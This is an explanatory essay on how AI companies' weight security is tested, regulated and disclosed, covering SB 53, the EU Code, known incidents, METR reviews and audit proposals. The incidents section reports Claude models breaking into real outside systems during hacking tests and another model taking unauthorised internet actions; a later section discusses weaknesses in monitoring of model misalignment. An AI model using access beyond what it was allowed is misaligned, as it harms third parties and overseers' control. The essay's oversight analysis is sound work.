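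OpenAI's 2025 framework comes closest to addressing the publication of tests. Its possible security controls include regular outside audits, with public summaries of the findings "where appropriate", which OpenAI would decide.

These are all statements of policy, and outsiders may not find out whether a company meets its own target. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a leader of the SL5 Task Force, said that the companies' actual security levels were "not publicly stated anywhere". She guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She works with these companies and still had to guess, so an ordinary customer is unlikely to know their security levels.

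### What the law requires

The European Union and California both adopted rules in 2025 that cover the security of advanced models. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The main duties in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) are mandatory for large developers.

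| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers to stop** | The company decides, but must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state | The company decides |
| **Outside testing** | Outside reviews and red-teaming are among the expected measures, but a company may substitute others | The company must describe how it uses outside assessors, but needn't have them test its security |
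| **Publication** | Summaries of the company's framework and model reports, where necessary to deal with the risks | The company's framework, including how it secures unreleased weights |
| **Theft of weights** | Report to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it | Report to the state within 15 days of discovery, if the theft led to death or injury |

Neither set of rules requires a company to publish the results of a security test, and both let it remove sensitive details from what it does publish. Under SB 53, the company must explain, as far as it can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

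The reporting duties don't help with unnoticed theft, because they begin only when the company discovers it. SB 53's provision on theft also leaves out most thefts that a company notices, because it covers only those that lead to injury. If a foreign government copied a model and used it quietly for research, the theft might never injure anyone, so the company wouldn't have to report it under that provision.

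### How known incidents came to light

The public record of security incidents at these companies comes from journalists, prosecutors, outside security firms and occasionally the companies themselves.

| Company | What happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of internal data, starting in 2020 | An outside security firm found the data in 2023 |
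| Google | An engineer copied confidential files in 2022 and 2023 | Google checked old network records after learning of his role at a Chinese company |
| Meta | Someone leaked the weights of a model shared with researchers in 2023 | Copies appeared online |
| OpenAI | An intruder read employees' discussions on an internal forum in early 2023 | A newspaper reported it in 2024 |
| xAI | An employee accidentally published a key to private models in 2025 | An outside security firm noticed it |
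| Anthropic | Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during tests, in four incidents | Anthropic searched records of past tests |

The Google case shows the value of old logs. Thiergart says the engineer took more than 500 documents about chip design. The material was research know-how, not model weights. According to the American indictment, he uploaded files for about a year, until May 2023, and Google discovered the uploads around the end of 2023. If Google had kept its logs for only 90 days, as many companies do, it would have had no record of them.

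OpenAI told its employees about the forum intrusion in 2023 but didn't tell the public. Its executives reportedly saw no need because the intruder hadn't taken information about customers or partners. The decision may have been reasonable as far as customers were concerned, but for more than a year it left outsiders with a better impression of OpenAI's security than the facts supported.

In Anthropic's case, the intruders were its own models, and nobody stole anything from the company. An outside partner had built simulated networks in which Claude could practise hacking, and Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access. A configuration error gave it access, and it broke into real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three incidents partly to "a failure of operational security" and partly to the models' own behaviour.

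Anthropic found those three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what the models did. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, about seven months after the incident, and only because it was gathering material to show METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models.

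Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four was a useful check on the method, but at the 95 per cent confidence level, that result is compatible with a search that catches as few as 47 per cent of such incidents. Even that figure may be too high, because the four incidents came from the same partner's tests and Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

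AISI reported in August 2026 that, during one of its own tests, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. OpenAI published a full technical report that month on an incident involving an internal research model, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar. The office asked Anthropic for a similarly detailed report. It also asked two questions worth asking of any company that claims to have found every incident: whether anyone had collected network logs from the test systems, and who was responsible for reviewing them.

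### What METR learned from private evidence

No outsider has publicly compared an AI company's full red-team report with what the company said about it. The closest parallel concerns a different danger, misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers don't want. In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers had read the internal version of Anthropic's August report, including examples that the public version left out.

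METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The withheld examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This monitoring watches what Anthropic's own models do. A company might be poor at that and good at catching thieves, or the reverse, so the review isn't evidence that anyone could steal Claude's weights. But it does show how a public report can leave careful readers too optimistic even if everything in it is true. There may have been a good reason to withhold the examples, because describing what the monitoring missed could help a model or a person evade it.

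This was a fairly light review. METR saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions during Anthropic's checks. Reading one unredacted document was enough to change METR's opinion of the monitoring, and companies could allow the same access to their red-team reports with little effort.

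METR had much more access for a later study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But the public report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it.

That study also shows how much a company can leave out by saying only that a figure is below a threshold. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought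 the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The result of a red-team exercise could mislead in the same way. "The testers did not reach the weights" is true whether the team never got past the first laptop or needed just one more approval when its time ran out.

#### Employee-like access

Anthropic has since changed its terms. The Japanese news report *Anthropic gives six METR staff near-employee access* (Akinai, 2026) says that, starting in October, six people from METR could use almost the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave them computers and office space, and it cannot veto their publishing an analysis of its risks.

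Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared such arrangements to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few people, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

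The objection about METR's lack of authority is hard to answer, because a bank can't turn its supervisors away and British regulators can order it to take a red-team test, while METR depends on an invitation. The worry about independence is also reasonable, but METR criticised Anthropic's evidence quite sharply in its October review, published about a month after Gyges wrote. Checking weight security poses a further problem, because METR specialises in evaluating AI models, and breaking into a well-defended network is a different job.

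### The case for secrecy and the case against

Publishing a full red-team report would help attackers, because it describes weaknesses that the company may not have repaired yet. Even a report of a test that found no weaknesses would show a thief which routes to avoid. Publication could also make the tests worse, since a company that expects the results to become public has more reason to order an easy test.

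But secrecy leaves everyone outside the company relying on assurances they can't check. Customers, governments and rival companies all have an interest in whether a dangerous model can be stolen. The company can also use security as an excuse to withhold information that is merely embarrassing.

Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's November study were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That makes sense for a study of how Anthropic does research, but it is a weaker reason to withhold a security test's result, because knowing whether testers got in wouldn't help a rival build a better model.

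*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues more broadly against relying on private reviews. Auditors can verify a claim only if people agree on what would satisfy it, and there are no settled ways to measure the risk of losing control of AI. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't criticise it and standards can't develop. This problem is less serious for computer security, at least against criminals, because testers have decades of experience with them. Cotra's argument applies more strongly to defences against the most capable states, where experts disagree about whether any of the proposed measures would work.

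Much of the dispute goes away once the contents of a test report are considered separately.

| Detail of a test | What outsiders could learn | How much it would help an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Class of attacker imitated, size of the team, length of the test | How hard the test was | Little |
| Access and help given to the testers | Which defences the test skipped | Little, if described in general terms |
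| Whether the testers reached the weights, and whether anyone noticed | The main result | Some, if the result was bad |
| Share of serious findings repaired and retested | Whether the test led to better security | Little |
| Systems left out of the test | Where the result doesn't apply | A lot, if named |
| The weaknesses themselves | How serious they were | A lot before repair, less afterwards |

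A company could publish the first four rows after making urgent repairs, and keep the last two confidential. Even the first row alone would be useful. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a company's defences are inadequate against criminals, then hears that the company passed a red-team test. If the test's sensitivity was equally likely to be 80 or 10 per cent, the outsider's estimate would fall to about 12 per cent. If the company gave enough detail for the outsider to tell which test it was, the estimate would fall to 5 per cent for the stronger test but only to 18 per cent for the weaker one.

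A company that has run a strong test of its security should want to publish the details, since they would make it look better. If some companies did so, silence from the others would start to look suspicious. While nearly all of them publish nothing, staying silent does a company little harm.

### Different reports for different readers

Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which auditors write one full report and the company shares different amounts of it with different people. The board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators would get all of it. The public would get a summary or a redacted version that still explained the scope, the conclusions and the reasoning. The most sensitive material might go only to a few of the auditors, who would have to read it at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement.

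Brundage and colleagues also want each audit report to state how much confidence it deserves, using four AI Assurance Levels. At AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all developers of the most advanced AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

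These levels measure the quality of the audit, unlike RAND's security levels, which measure the security itself. An AAL-4 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's security was very poor.

Some of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR, so they have a stake in it. Sending the full report to regulators would still clearly improve on the present arrangement. A board has some of the same reasons as management to keep a bad result quiet, whereas a regulator could compare the full report with the public summary and object if the summary was misleading.

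Companies could now adopt a more modest safeguard, based on the terms METR negotiated with Anthropic. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the November study, but METR could disclose the removals and say whether important findings depended on the missing evidence. METR also published a table describing, in general terms, what it could and couldn't discuss. If a red-team summary were written under the same terms, readers would at least know how much of the evidence was missing.

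Companies may need a separate channel for reporting incidents. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents as the second most important of all the projects they considered. With a trusted system for exchanging reports between AI companies and governments, one victim could warn the others without telling the public, or other attackers, how the intruders got in. Such warnings could be especially useful to AI companies, since several hold similar secrets and the same thief may well target them all.

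Even the highest level of audit protects only against a dishonest company. If a company doesn't know about a theft, the auditors will miss it too unless they search the systems themselves, even if the company answers every question truthfully and hands over every document it has.
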